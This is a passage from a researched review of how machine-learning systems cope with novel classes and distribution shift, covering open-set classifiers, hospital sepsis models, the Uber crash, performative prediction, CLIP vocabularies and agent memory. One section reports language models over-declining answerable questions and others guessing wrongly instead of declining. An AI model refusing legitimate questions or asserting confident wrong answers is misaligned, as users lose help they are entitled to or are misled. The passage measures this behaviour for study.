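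The F-score better shows how PLDA performs in use. Kaymak and colleagues chose the detection thresholds by experiment so that precision and recall would be similar, which makes both about 79%. The ecologists couldn't tune a threshold this way before they had labelled pictures of new animals. New classes were also very common in the tests. If half of the pictures counted as novel, a precision and recall of 79% would imply a false-alarm rate of 21%. At the same rates, in a forest where 1% of the pictures show new animals, fewer than 4% of the pictures PLDA flagged as new would actually show one.

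No people took part in the tests either. PLDA read each label from the dataset, so it got labels immediately and could request them without limit. It treats a new class as well learned once it has 30 labelled pictures, so the 100 new classes in TinyImageNet require at least 3,000 label requests. Kaymak and colleagues found that a threshold of 50 pictures would raise accuracy by only 0.36 points, while a threshold of 30 reduces the number of label requests by about 26%.

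PLDA also counts pictures, not separate visits, so with wildlife cameras, six bursts of one badger could complete the 30 updates in an evening.

PLDA's accuracy also depends heavily on its features. The results in the table use DINOv2, which learned from 142 million unlabelled images. Those images may have included many of the supposedly new classes, so the features may already have separated them. Kaymak and colleagues also tried a smaller network, trained on labelled images from which they had removed 389 classes similar to those in the tests. PLDA's average accuracy fell to 66.7% and its F-score to 66.4%, while joint fine-tuning of the same network reached an average accuracy of 71.6%. The smaller network also differs from DINOv2 in size and training method, so the drop doesn't show how much the overlap matters. But updating the means won't separate badgers from boar if the network's features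 don't distinguish them.

### Learning without human labels

In *OpenHAIV*, Xiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) describe a system that finds and learns new classes without human help. It detects unfamiliar images, clusters them, and trains its classifier on the clusters as if they were labelled classes. They tested it on OpenEarthSensing, a collection of satellite and aerial images in 189 classes. The system first learned 94 classes from labelled images, then had to learn the other 95 from unlabelled images of both known and new classes.

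Accuracy fell from 91.3% after the first stage to between 28.9% and 51.3% after the second, depending on the detector and the incremental-learning method. Xiang and colleagues attribute the drop to errors in the new classes' data. The detectors were right on 91% to 94% of known images but only 55% to 64% of novel ones, so the system missed many novel images before it could group them.

Better detection didn't always lead to better learning, though. A detector called ViM was more accurate than softmax on both known and novel images, but when combined with iCaRL, a replay method, it led to a final accuracy of 33.8%, compared with 50.3% for softmax. What the classifier learns could depend on which images the detector misses and whether its mistakes fall into the same groups, and overall detection accuracy doesn't measure either.

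These results aren't directly comparable with PLDA's, because the images and networks differ. Missing labels are also only one reason for the drop, since Xiang and colleagues still found severe forgetting when they tested ordinary class-incremental learning on the same collection with correct labels.

Another of their tests suggests how much a few labels can help. A method called SAVC first learned 109 classes from many labelled images and then learned the other 80 in groups of ten. Its final accuracy on all 189 classes was 66.6% with five labelled images per new class and 59.6% with one, which was still above the best result without labels. Starting with 15 more classes gave SAVC some advantage, but one label for each new class is far less work than the 30 that PLDA needs.

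## How do real deployments violate these assumptions?

In the tests of PLDA and OpenHAIV, researchers chose which classes would be new, but nobody controls this in a real deployment. A hospital that installs a prediction model may differ from the training data in its patients, its routines and even its definition of the disease, and it can be hard to tell afterwards which of these differences caused the errors.

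### A new place or population

Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to infection that makes organs fail, and doctors often struggle to recognise it early. More than half of US hospitals and health systems use software from Epic Systems, which offers a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on about 38,500 stays at their hospital in 2018 and 2019, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. Fierce Healthcare reports that the model's AUROC there was 63%, compared with 76% to 83% in Epic's own documents. At the hospital's chosen threshold, the model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of sepsis cases. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

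The possible answers were still sepsis or no sepsis, so the closed-world assumption held. The IID assumption failed, partly because the population was new and partly because sepsis was labelled differently. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria instead and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. This change in labelling is a form of concept shift, like the ecologists' change to their labelling rules. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that the two sides defined the onset of sepsis differently. The gap between 63% and Epic's figures therefore doesn't measure the effect of moving to a new hospital.

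Epic replied that hospitals need to tune the model before using it and that Michigan's threshold was low. The threshold affects the number of false alarms but not the AUROC, which is calculated across all thresholds.

Comparing hospitals gives better evidence about populations. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. The model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. The researchers suggest that in sicker patients, sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the AUROC of this first version ranged from 47%, slightly worse than chance, to 83% across all outside evaluations.

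Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can fine-tune on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 82% in Michigan to 92% at MetroHealth in Cleveland, and it beat the first version at every site. All four sites had fine-tuned the new version, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from local data and how much from a better model.

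Even after fine-tuning, the hospitals needed different alert thresholds. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to flag every patient who scored 14 or more out of 100, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia could set the threshold at 37. The model again did worse at the large referral hospitals, which had more sepsis and more complex patients. The figures leave out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet, because the model's scores are unreliable for them. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases in Michigan.

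### Comparisons that isolate the shift

Several things change at once in a hospital, so researchers have also looked for cases where they could change just one. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original collection procedures as closely as they could. Existing classifiers lost 3 to 15 percentage points of accuracy on the new CIFAR-10 images and 11 to 14 on the new ImageNet images. Each new ImageNet test set had 10,000 images, so the margin of error is about 1.4 points by Hoeffding's inequality, too small for chance to explain the loss.

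Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. Classifiers that did better on the old images generally also did better on the new ones, which counts against the suspicion that years of tuning on the same test images had inflated the old scores. The new data wasn't identically distributed, even though the classes were the same and the researchers were trying to reproduce the old distribution.

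WILDS, a benchmark that Pang Wei Koh and colleagues released in 2021, collects shifts that arise in practice. Its ten datasets include wildlife pictures from new camera locations and medical images from new hospitals. Methods designed to cope with shift often did no better than ordinary training on these datasets. In *Wild-Time*, Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) later found similar results for changes over time.

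### The passage of time

Yao and colleagues trained models on data from before a cut-off date and tested them on later data. The table compares how models with ordinary training performed on held-out data from the training period and on later data. The figures are accuracy in per cent, except those for deaths in hospital, which are AUROC.

| Task | Training period | Later period | Drop in points |
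|---|---|---|---|
| Sex of the student in a US yearbook photograph | 98.0 | 79.5 | 18.5 |
| Land use in a satellite image | 58.1 | 54.1 | 4.0 |
| Readmission to hospital within 15 days | 73.0 | 61.3 | 11.7 |
| Death in hospital | 90.9 | 72.9 | 18.0 |
| Topic of a news headline | 79.4 | 70.4 | 9.0 |
| Subject category of a research paper | 53.8 | 45.9 | 7.8 |

The average drop is 11.5 points. Yao and colleagues tried 13 training methods. Some helped on particular tasks, but none was consistently better than ordinary training. For example, updating the model one period at a time raised accuracy on later research papers from 45.9% to about 50%, but lowered it on later satellite images from 54% to 44%.

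These figures don't show how often models decay, because Yao and colleagues included only datasets with a substantial drop. They also don't measure the effect of novel classes. For the news headlines, the researchers kept only the 11 topics that appeared in every year, so the test was closed-world.

The rate of decay depends on the model as well as the data. In a newer comparison, *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) trained many kinds of network on yearbook photographs up to a given year and tested them on every later period. Convolutional networks, which look for small local patterns anywhere in an image, were the most accurate within the training period, at up to 92.8%, but lost about 14 points on later years. A small network with no built-in information about which pixels are adjacent lost only 7 points. Holzinger and Colletti suggest that the most accurate networks relied on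 details, such as those around the eyes, that separated the sexes well in one period but not in the next.

They conclude that the model with the best score on held-out data is often the least robust after deployment. That model can still be the better choice. Averaged over later years, the convolutional networks were right about 79% of the time, and the steadier small network only about 62%. The convolutional networks lost this advantage only on photographs taken very long after the training period, when every model was close to guessing.

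### Stale models and harder data

Accuracy can also fall because the new data are harder, in which case retraining won't restore it. To separate the two causes, Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, compare an old model with one trained on data from the later period:

g(t, τ) = A(t, τ) / A(τ, τ)

Here A(t, τ) is the accuracy at time τ of a model trained at time t. Suppose the ecologists' classifier was 92% accurate in its first year and 80% in its fifth, and a classifier newly trained in the fifth year reaches 84%. Then g is 80/84, or 95%. Retraining would recover only four of the 12 points lost. The other eight were lost because the pictures became harder to classify, perhaps as the undergrowth thickened.

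Iovine and colleagues argue that this explains part of the decay on yearbook photographs, because the two sexes look less distinct in later decades. Yao and colleagues had run further experiments in which they also trained on later data, and then attributed the drops in their benchmark to the shift. Both can be partly right, since a change in fashion can make an old model wrong and also make the task harder.

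Iovine and colleagues found that, on satellite images, a model kept at least 60% of a newly trained model's accuracy for about five years on average. That standard is lenient, since an old model would pass with 36% accuracy if a new one had 60%. Their other measure adds up the yearly changes in a model's accuracy and signals drift once the total passes a limit. For eight of the ten starting years, it detected no drift within the six years they could observe.

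### When periodic retraining is enough

Some tasks change so little that updating the model on a simple schedule is enough. Holzinger and Colletti also trained models to sort research papers into seven broad subjects, and most of these models lost only about 3 points on papers from later years. The vocabulary of a field changes slowly, and the models used text features from a network that had already learned much of it.

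A task can also be closed because of how people phrase it. Whether a patient has sepsis is a yes-or-no question, so a new disease can't add a third answer. The disease can still cause errors by changing what patients without sepsis look like, but that is data shift, which engineers can correct by retraining the model on data from recent patients.

For gradual changes in medical data, such as an ageing population, *dashi* (2026) recommends retraining and recalibrating on a schedule, because a slow decline may otherwise go unnoticed. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) treats the frequency of such interventions as a trade-off between reliability and cost. A simple calculation illustrates the trade-off. Suppose accuracy falls steadily by r points a year and each update restores it fully. If an update costs c, and each lost point costs b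 for every year it lasts, then updating every T years has an average yearly cost of

c/T + brT/2

The second term comes from an average loss of rT/2 points between updates. The total is lowest when

T = √( 2c / (br) )

If an update takes the ecologists 16 days, each lost point of accuracy adds four days of corrections a year, and accuracy falls by two points a year, they should retrain every √(32/8) = 2 years. If accuracy falls four times as fast, they should retrain every year.

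The calculation assumes that the decline is steady and that people can correct mistakes later. Mistakes in a species count or a search engine for research papers can usually wait for the next update, but a self-driving car's mistake may kill somebody before any engineer sees the data.

### Objects and situations outside the design

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

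The car's software sorted objects into vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists and "other". It used each object's earlier positions and a typical goal for its class to predict where the object would go. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, the goal was normally to continue along the lane. Objects in the "other" class had no goal, so the software treated them as standing still. Whenever the software changed an object's class, it stopped using the object's earlier positions.

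| Seconds before impact | Class given to the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, changing several times | Standing still or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
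| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's lane |

The sensors detected her in time. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was about 243 feet away and travelling at 45 miles an hour. It could have stopped in roughly 140 feet within the software's braking limits. But the software discarded her earlier movement each time it assigned her a new class, so it never detected that she was walking steadily across the road. It recognised an emergency only at 1.2 seconds before impact, with about 75 feet left. It then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do in case of false alarms, and the car hit her at 39 miles an hour.

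The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the human operator's inattention. She was looking at a phone and would probably have had time to react if she had been watching the road. The NTSB also criticised Uber's safety culture and how the company handled the software's known limits.

The software already had a "pedestrian" category, so the woman didn't belong to a novel class. A person pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from a crosswalk, is what Liu and colleagues called a contextual novelty in 2022, like their example of a deer in a city street. The NTSB found that the software's design didn't account for people crossing outside crosswalks. The software could predict such a crossing from a person's speed, but only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified the woman as one.

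The software could also put an object in none of its main classes, much as an open-set recogniser does, and it did so several times. This didn't help, because it treated unknown objects as stationary. Liu and colleagues advise that self-driving cars find out whether a new object is moving, and in which direction, before trying to identify it, which addresses this fault. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes.

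Uber said its revised software would have identified the woman and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019). But Uber's engineers knew about this crash when they revised the software, so success on it, like a low training error, is weak evidence of how the software would handle the next unfamiliar situation.

More recently, the US road safety regulator opened a review of 2,895 vehicles from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, in November 2026. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the review concerns incidents in which Waymo's cars passed school buses that had stopped with red lights flashing or a stop arm out. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), Waymo finished updating its cars in November 2025, but most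 of the incidents the regulator had identified happened after that. Waymo says it has had no citations since March 2026.

The regulator hasn't established the cause. The cars may have failed to recognise an unusual scene, or they may have recognised the bus and responded wrongly, in which case the assumptions about the data may still have held. Either way, the incidents show why engineers should test a fix on new cases from the road.

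### Predictions that change the data

In all these cases, the choice of model didn't affect the data. In spam filtering it does, because spammers adapt to whichever filter is in use. A test set collected under the old filter therefore doesn't represent the messages that a new one will face. Fraudsters also adapt to detection models, and a bank that blocks a suspicious payment may never learn whether it was fraudulent.

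In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues gave this problem a general theory under the name performative prediction. If θ stands for the model in use and P_θ for the distribution of the data it then meets, the model's error in deployment is

R(θ) = P_θ( f_θ(x) ≠ y )

The model θ affects both its predictions and the data those predictions produce. Ordinary training accounts only for the effect on predictions and treats the data as fixed.

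Suppose a model forecasts the percentage of patients on a ward who will catch an infection, and nurses take more care when the forecast is higher, so that a forecast of p% leads to a true rate of (10 − 0.5p)%. A model trained before anyone saw its forecasts predicts 10%, and the nurses' extra care brings the rate down to 5%. Engineers retrain it to predict 5%, the nurses relax, and the rate rises to 7.5%. Two more rounds of retraining bring rates of 6.25% and 6.9%, and the process eventually settles at about 6.7%, where the forecast leads to the rate it predicts.

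Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. They prove that repeated retraining leads to one if the data respond weakly enough to the model and the loss function meets certain conditions. In the example, each retraining halves the distance to the stable point because the rate changes by half a point for each point in the forecast. If the rate changed by more than one point, each retraining would swing the forecast further from the stable point. A stable forecast isn't necessarily the most useful one. A forecast of 20% would be completely wrong but would bring the infection rate to zero.

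The sepsis model may have a similar effect. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered both antibiotics and a laboratory culture. An alert might prompt those orders and so help create the label that makes the alert look correct. They found that the share of patients with sepsis stayed close to its historical level after the new version arrived, and all four health systems had already been using alerts from the first version. This makes a large effect less likely, but the alerts could still have changed which patients got the label.

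### Agents that face sudden novelty

AI safety researchers became interested in distributional shift because a system that acts on its mistakes can do harm before anyone notices them. Dario Amodei and colleagues listed it among five practical research problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). Their example was a cleaning robot that learns to clean an office and then uses the same methods on a factory floor, where they may be dangerous.

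In 2020 the machine-learning researcher Pat Langley called for agents that can respond on their own to sudden, lasting changes in their surroundings. Langley argued that researchers had studied the necessary abilities separately but had not combined them in one system. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, had started the SAIL-ON programme on this problem in 2019. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) describes how the programme worked and what it found.

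Holder and colleagues' open-world AI is more demanding than open-world learning as Liu and colleagues define it. The agent has to detect a sudden change and adapt to it by itself, quickly and with little experience. Holder and colleagues exclude self-driving fleets that send data back to engineers for retraining, because people carry out the adaptation.

In most research on novelty, the same people build the system and choose the novelties, so they can prepare the system for them. In SAIL-ON, six teams designed the tests and ten other teams built the agents without knowing what would change. The tests included Monopoly, Minecraft, Angry Birds and image recognition. By the end, each agent had to handle eight types of novelty in three of these domains and in a military one. Holder and colleagues illustrate the types with chess examples, such as rooks and bishops swapping starting positions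 or captured pieces returning to the board after a delay. Only some of the eight types involve anything like a new class.

A trial began with ordinary rounds, and at some unannounced point the novelty appeared. The evaluators compared each agent with a strong baseline that had no means of adapting. One measure divides the agent's performance after the change by the baseline's performance before it. Another gives the agent's share of their combined performance after the change:

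P_agent / (P_agent + P_baseline)

Suppose the baseline won 80% of games before the change and 30% after it, while the agent won 60% after it. The first measure is 60/80, or 75%, so the agent didn't fully reach the baseline's old level. The second is 60/(60 + 30), or 67%, where 50% would mean the agent did no better than the baseline after the change.

How well an agent coped did not depend directly on how accurately it detected novelty. Some agents performed almost as well as before because their strategy didn't rely on whatever had changed. Detection is essential for a classifier that needs a new label, as Kim and colleagues' theorems show, but an agent that only has to keep winning games may do well without noticing the change.

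Describing the novelty did not help agents much either. This is evidence against Liu and colleagues' proposal that a system should characterise a novelty before responding to it, at least for the descriptions SAIL-ON's agents produced. The hotel robot might still benefit, because it only uses the description to choose among a few possible responses.

Holder and colleagues also found that agents that play games and agents that classify images need different methods. A game-playing agent can try a move and observe the result, but an image classifier needs someone to provide labels, as the ecologists' classifier would for badgers.

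They acknowledge two weaknesses in the evidence. Keeping the novelties secret makes the results harder for other researchers to verify, and nobody has found a way to measure in advance how difficult a novelty is. An agent's score therefore depends on which novelties the evaluators chose. In related tests published in 2024, which changed the physics of an Angry Birds simulator, people still adapted better than the AI agents.

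## Do large pretrained models still make the closed-world assumption?

The methods described so far need labelled photographs of badgers before a classifier can name one, but large pretrained models often don't. CLIP, whose features improved several of the earlier detectors, was trained on captioned images, probably including many with the word "badger" in the caption. It may therefore recognise a badger even if the ecologists have never labelled one, provided "badger" is on the list of names it is given. The closed-world assumption is then that every image matches a name on that list, rather than a class with labelled examples.

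### Classifying by name

Qin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary-Incomplete Unsupervised Vision-Language Model Adaptation*, explain how CLIP classifies images. The model has one encoder for images and one for text, and both produce lists of numbers in the same space. The ecologists put each class name into a phrase such as "a photo of a boar", and CLIP chooses the name whose numbers are most similar to those of the picture. To get probabilities, it divides each similarity by a constant, τ, which controls how strongly the best match dominates, and then applies the softmax function. This is called open-vocabulary classification because people can change the class names without retraining the model.

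Suppose a badger picture has a similarity of 0.29 to "boar", 0.24 to "deer" and 0.22 to "fox", and τ is 0.01. The probability of "boar" is 99%. If the ecologists add "badger" and its similarity is 0.32, the probability of "badger" is 95% and that of "boar" falls to 5%, although the picture and the network haven't changed. Without the right name, CLIP makes the same mistake as the ecologists' original classifier, with the same confidence.

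Adding a name takes seconds, far less than collecting pictures and retraining, but somebody has to think of the name. The ecologists could list every mammal in the world, but each extra name is another possible wrong match, and the list still wouldn't include a fault such as dirt on the lens. They could also reject pictures with a low similarity to every name, but they would again have to choose a rejection score and a threshold.

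The wording of the list also affects recognition. In *Evaluation of Vision-Language Models Across Diverse Coastal Environments*, Knoop, Samuelson and colleagues (2026) tested models of this kind on images from the coast of Oahu, Hawaii, and found that alternative names substantially improved recognition of several coastal classes. A low score for one name therefore doesn't prove that a model can't recognise the thing it refers to.

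### Three meanings of "new"

For a pretrained model, a class can be new in at least three ways:

- It is missing from the task's labels or list of names, like the badger.
- It is rare or absent in the pretraining data, as an undescribed species of moth would be.
- It arose after the training cutoff, the date when the developers stopped collecting data. COVID-19 would be new in this sense to a model trained in 2018.

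All three cases count as novel classes under Liu and colleagues' definition, which depends only on whether the training data had labelled examples. But they differ greatly in difficulty for CLIP, which may need only a name to recognise the badger but may need pictures and an expert's help for the moth.

The categories can also overlap. If taxonomists name a moth next year, the name is newer than the cutoff, but photographs of the moth may already be in the pretraining data under the name of a similar species. A wallaby that reaches the forest after deployment is new there, though CLIP may have processed thousands of pictures of wallabies. People who use a model usually can't check whether its pretraining data included a class, because few developers publish the full data.

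Multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text, can be much worse at recognizing rare classes. For *FishNet++* (2025), Khan, Radwan and colleagues collected 99,556 images of 17,393 fish species and asked such models to name the species. GPT-4o was right on 17.9% of images of the more frequent species, but on only 1.2% of images of species with one or two pictures in the collection. It named the genus correctly more often, at 34.2% and 14.1%. Species that are rare in this collection are probably rarer in the pretraining data too, though not always. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current models may do much better.

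Another test suggests that part of the problem was missing knowledge rather than poor image recognition. Khan and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL, an open model, to translate between the common and scientific names of fish, which requires no image. It succeeded 3.6% of the time, compared with 40.0% for a set of 200 bird species.

Evidence about the training cutoff is harder to interpret. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) tests language models on human-written puzzles, and weaker models lost more accuracy than stronger ones on puzzles from after the cutoff. But new puzzles aren't new classes. The weaker models may have relied more on remembered answers to the old puzzles. If so, their accuracy fell more because they had no remembered answers to the new ones, not because the puzzles were a new kind of question.

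### Do newer models recognise more concepts?

*What Remains OOD?* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) introduced OODConceptBench, which tests whether CLIP and similar models recognise unusual concepts. It covers 560 concepts in seven categories, including fictional things, cultural objects, fine textures and concepts affected by change over time. Its 30,752 images come from the web and from image generators. Luo and colleagues also selected a harder subset of 14,285 images that an early CLIP model matched poorly to the names of their concepts.

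Luo and colleagues tested 37 models. Similarity scores from different models aren't on the same scale, so they set a separate threshold for each model. They took 2,000 ordinary reference images, found each image's highest similarity to any of the benchmark's concepts, and set the threshold so that only about 5% of these scores exceeded it. A model "recognises" a benchmark image if the image's similarity to the correct concept is above the model's threshold.

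| Release year | Number of models | Recognition on the full set (%) | Recognition on the harder subset (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 5 | 61.6 | 22.8 |
| 2022 | 9 | 73.6 | 48.4 |
| 2023 | 16 | 62.9 | 41.1 |
| 2024 | 3 | 74.6 | 51.4 |
| 2025 | 4 | 72.5 | 52.4 |

No model reached 80% on the full set or 60% on the harder subset. Luo and colleagues conclude that later models aren't necessarily better, which is true of these averages, but the yearly groups aren't well matched. The 2023 group includes two models that scored only 0.5% and 10.6% on the harder subset. Without them, the group's average on that subset would be 46.2%, much closer to the 2022 figure. The 2021 score is low partly because the harder images were selected using an early CLIP model, and all five models from that year belong to the CLIP family.

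Comparing versions of the same model gives a more favourable picture of progress. SigLIP averaged 44.9% on the harder subset, and its successor, SigLIP2, averaged 52.4%, with gains in all seven categories. In the category for concepts affected by change over time, the average rose from 35.1% to 43.8%. But it isn't limited to things that appeared after a model's cutoff, so the gain doesn't show how well models handle such things.

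The test also requires less than classification does, because a badger picture counts as recognised if its similarity to "badger" is above the threshold, even if its similarity to "boar" is higher. The newest models in the test date from 2025 and only match images to text, so the results don't measure what the leading multimodal language models of late 2026 can recognise.

### What happens when the right name is missing

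Multimodal language models can answer in their own words instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*. They relabelled 31,250 ImageNet test images by hand, gave models the names of all 1,000 ImageNet classes and told them to choose one.

For 1,345 of the images, none of the 1,000 names was right. GPT-4o still chose a name from the list for about 84% of these images, and InternVL3.5, an open model, did so for more than 97%. The models were following instructions, but someone reading only their answers would have seen no sign that the list was incomplete.

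A model's answer can be better than any on the list of classes. For one photograph of a bird, GPT-4o answered "seagull", which isn't an ImageNet class. The human annotators, who also had to use the ImageNet names, had labelled the bird an albatross.

Kisel and colleagues also let the models answer freely, then used a text encoder to convert each answer to the most similar ImageNet name. The table shows percentage accuracy on the new labels. For the third column, they converted answers that were not on the supplied list in the same way, so that these could still count as correct.

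| Model | Supplied list, exact names only | Supplied list, other answers converted | Free answers, converted | Share of answers outside the supplied list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OV | 52.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3-VL | 71.4 | 74.4 | 76.7 | 10.5 |
| InternVL3.5 | 72.4 | 72.6 | 68.2 | 0.9 |
| GPT-4o | 81.3 | 82.4 | 77.6 | 5.3 |

Free answers raised LLaVA-OV's accuracy by 17.8 points, and more than half of that gain came from converting answers that the exact-match rule had marked wrong. Conversion hardly helped InternVL3.5, which nearly always answered from the list, and free answers lowered its accuracy by 4.2 points.

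Kisel and colleagues call the free-answer task "open-world", but their scoring converts each answer to one of 1,000 names, even an answer like "seagull", for which none of the names is correct. The results therefore show how well open answers fit a closed list, not how well the models name things outside it. They also counted any answer as correct for the 1,345 images without a valid label, so their accuracy figures don't reward a model for answering that none of the names fits.

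An incomplete list of classes can cause lasting errors if engineers use it to adapt a model. Qin and colleagues describe researchers who adapt CLIP to monitor certain species and later want to recognise others in the same wildlife pictures. Many adaptation methods have CLIP label the pictures, then train it on the labels it is most confident about. If "badger" isn't on the list, CLIP will label some badger pictures "boar", and training will reinforce the mistake.

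Qin and colleagues adapted CLIP to eight image collections with 30% of the class names left out, then tested it with the complete list. Unadapted CLIP had an average accuracy of 54.8%. Seven of the nine existing adaptation methods did worse, averaging between 49.6% and 52.6%. On the collection of 200 bird species, one method, GRIP, lowered accuracy from 51.8% to 40.7%. Adding the missing names for the test didn't undo the bias towards the names used in adaptation.

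Their own method, LSR, groups all the unlabelled pictures into twice as many clusters as there are names on the list. It discards very small clusters and uses the rest as extra, nameless classes during adaptation, so a picture of a badger doesn't have to be classified as a boar. LSR averaged 57.7%. It doesn't need the names of the missing classes, but it can't name a picture from one of them correctly until people add that name to the list.

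### When a language model should not answer

A language model that answers a question without knowing the answer resembles a classifier that labels a picture of a badger "boar". Declining to answer corresponds to rejecting the picture, and in both cases a model can reject too little or too much. *Know2Guess* (2026) measures both errors in language models. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, declined every question it should have declined, but also 36% of those it should have answered. Llama-3-8B declined only 11% of the questions it should have declined. Qwen3.5-9B struck a better balance, declining 92% of the questions it should have declined and 6% of those it should have answered.

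*AA-Omniscience* (2025) tests knowledge of facts in industry and academic subjects, without search tools. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong guesses among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026), by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, reported rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. All four models are recent and capable, so capability alone hasn't made models decline to answer when they should.

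A low rate of wrong guesses isn't enough to make a model useful, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. Suppose one model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on half of the rest, which makes 200 wrong answers. Another answers 300 correctly and guesses wrongly on a tenth of the rest, which makes 70. If a right answer adds one point and a wrong answer subtracts one, the first model scores 400 and the second 230. If a wrong answer subtracts five points, the scores are −400 and −50, so declining every question would be better than using either model.

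The comparison with open-set recognition is limited because a language model can put almost any answer into words, whereas a classifier with three labels cannot output the right answer for a badger. A language model's wrong answer also doesn't show that the subject is new to it. Its training data may cover badgers at length but not include how many live in one forest, or the model may have failed to retain the figure after training on it. The hallucination rate combines these cases, so it measures whether a model declines when it would otherwise be wrong, not whether it detects subjects missing from its training data.

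Models also fail on questions that contain nothing new. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that people find easy, in groups of four close variants. One is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a group.

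Part of that drop is expected by chance, since four independent tries with a 97% chance of success each would all succeed only 89% of the time. The result shows that models with high scores on single questions can still fail often in repeated use, but it isn't strong evidence that small changes to a question confuse the best models. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text. A detector for novel classes would be little use against these errors, because mugs and steam are familiar classes.

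### Learning while the weights stay fixed

Most deployed language models have frozen weights, so using them does not change the network. They can still use new information placed in their context, the material a model processes along with a question. The ecologists can add a few labelled badger pictures to the context, but the effect lasts only as long as the pictures stay there. With retrieval, the system searches a collection of documents, such as a field guide, and adds the relevant passages to the context. With written memory, the system also writes notes about its own experience and retrieves them later.

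In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested written memory in July 2026 on 97 simulated bank customer-service tasks. In each task, an AI agent talks to a customer played by another model and updates a database. It succeeds if the database ends up in the correct state. Every version of the agent could search the roughly 700 policy documents that contain the rules it must follow.

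Tablan and colleagues compared three conditions. In the first, the agent kept no notes. In the second, it was told after each conversation only whether it had succeeded, and then wrote a short rule. After a failure it could write only what to avoid, because it didn't know the right solution. In the third, a failed agent also received the correct sequence of actions before it wrote its rule. The rules had the form "when this happens, do that", and the agent had to search for them itself in later conversations.

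Each agent attempted every task four times, starting with an empty memory and finishing one round of all the tasks before beginning the next. Mistral Large, an open-weight model, was tested in all three conditions. Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, was tested in only two, the one without notes and the one with corrections. In a further test, each model could read the notes the other had written from corrections, but couldn't add to them.

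| Model and condition | Success per attempt (%) | Tasks solved at least once, of 97 | Successes repeated on the next attempt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, no notes | 6.4 | 13 | – |
| Mistral Large, told only success or failure | 10.3 | 16 | 88 |
| Mistral Large, given corrections | 17.0 | 32 | 65 |
| Mistral Large, reading Sonnet's notes | 28.9 | 51 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no notes | 24.8 | 40 | – |
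| Claude Sonnet 5, given corrections | 39.7 | 62 | 83 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, reading Mistral's notes | 31.4 | 46 | – |

The improvement came after the first round, as expected if the notes caused it. With corrections, Mistral Large solved nine tasks in the first round and 23 in the last, while Sonnet went from 26 to 48. Without notes, both stayed at about the same level. Of the 84 tasks that Mistral Large never solved without notes, it solved 22 at least once with corrections and five when told only whether it had succeeded.

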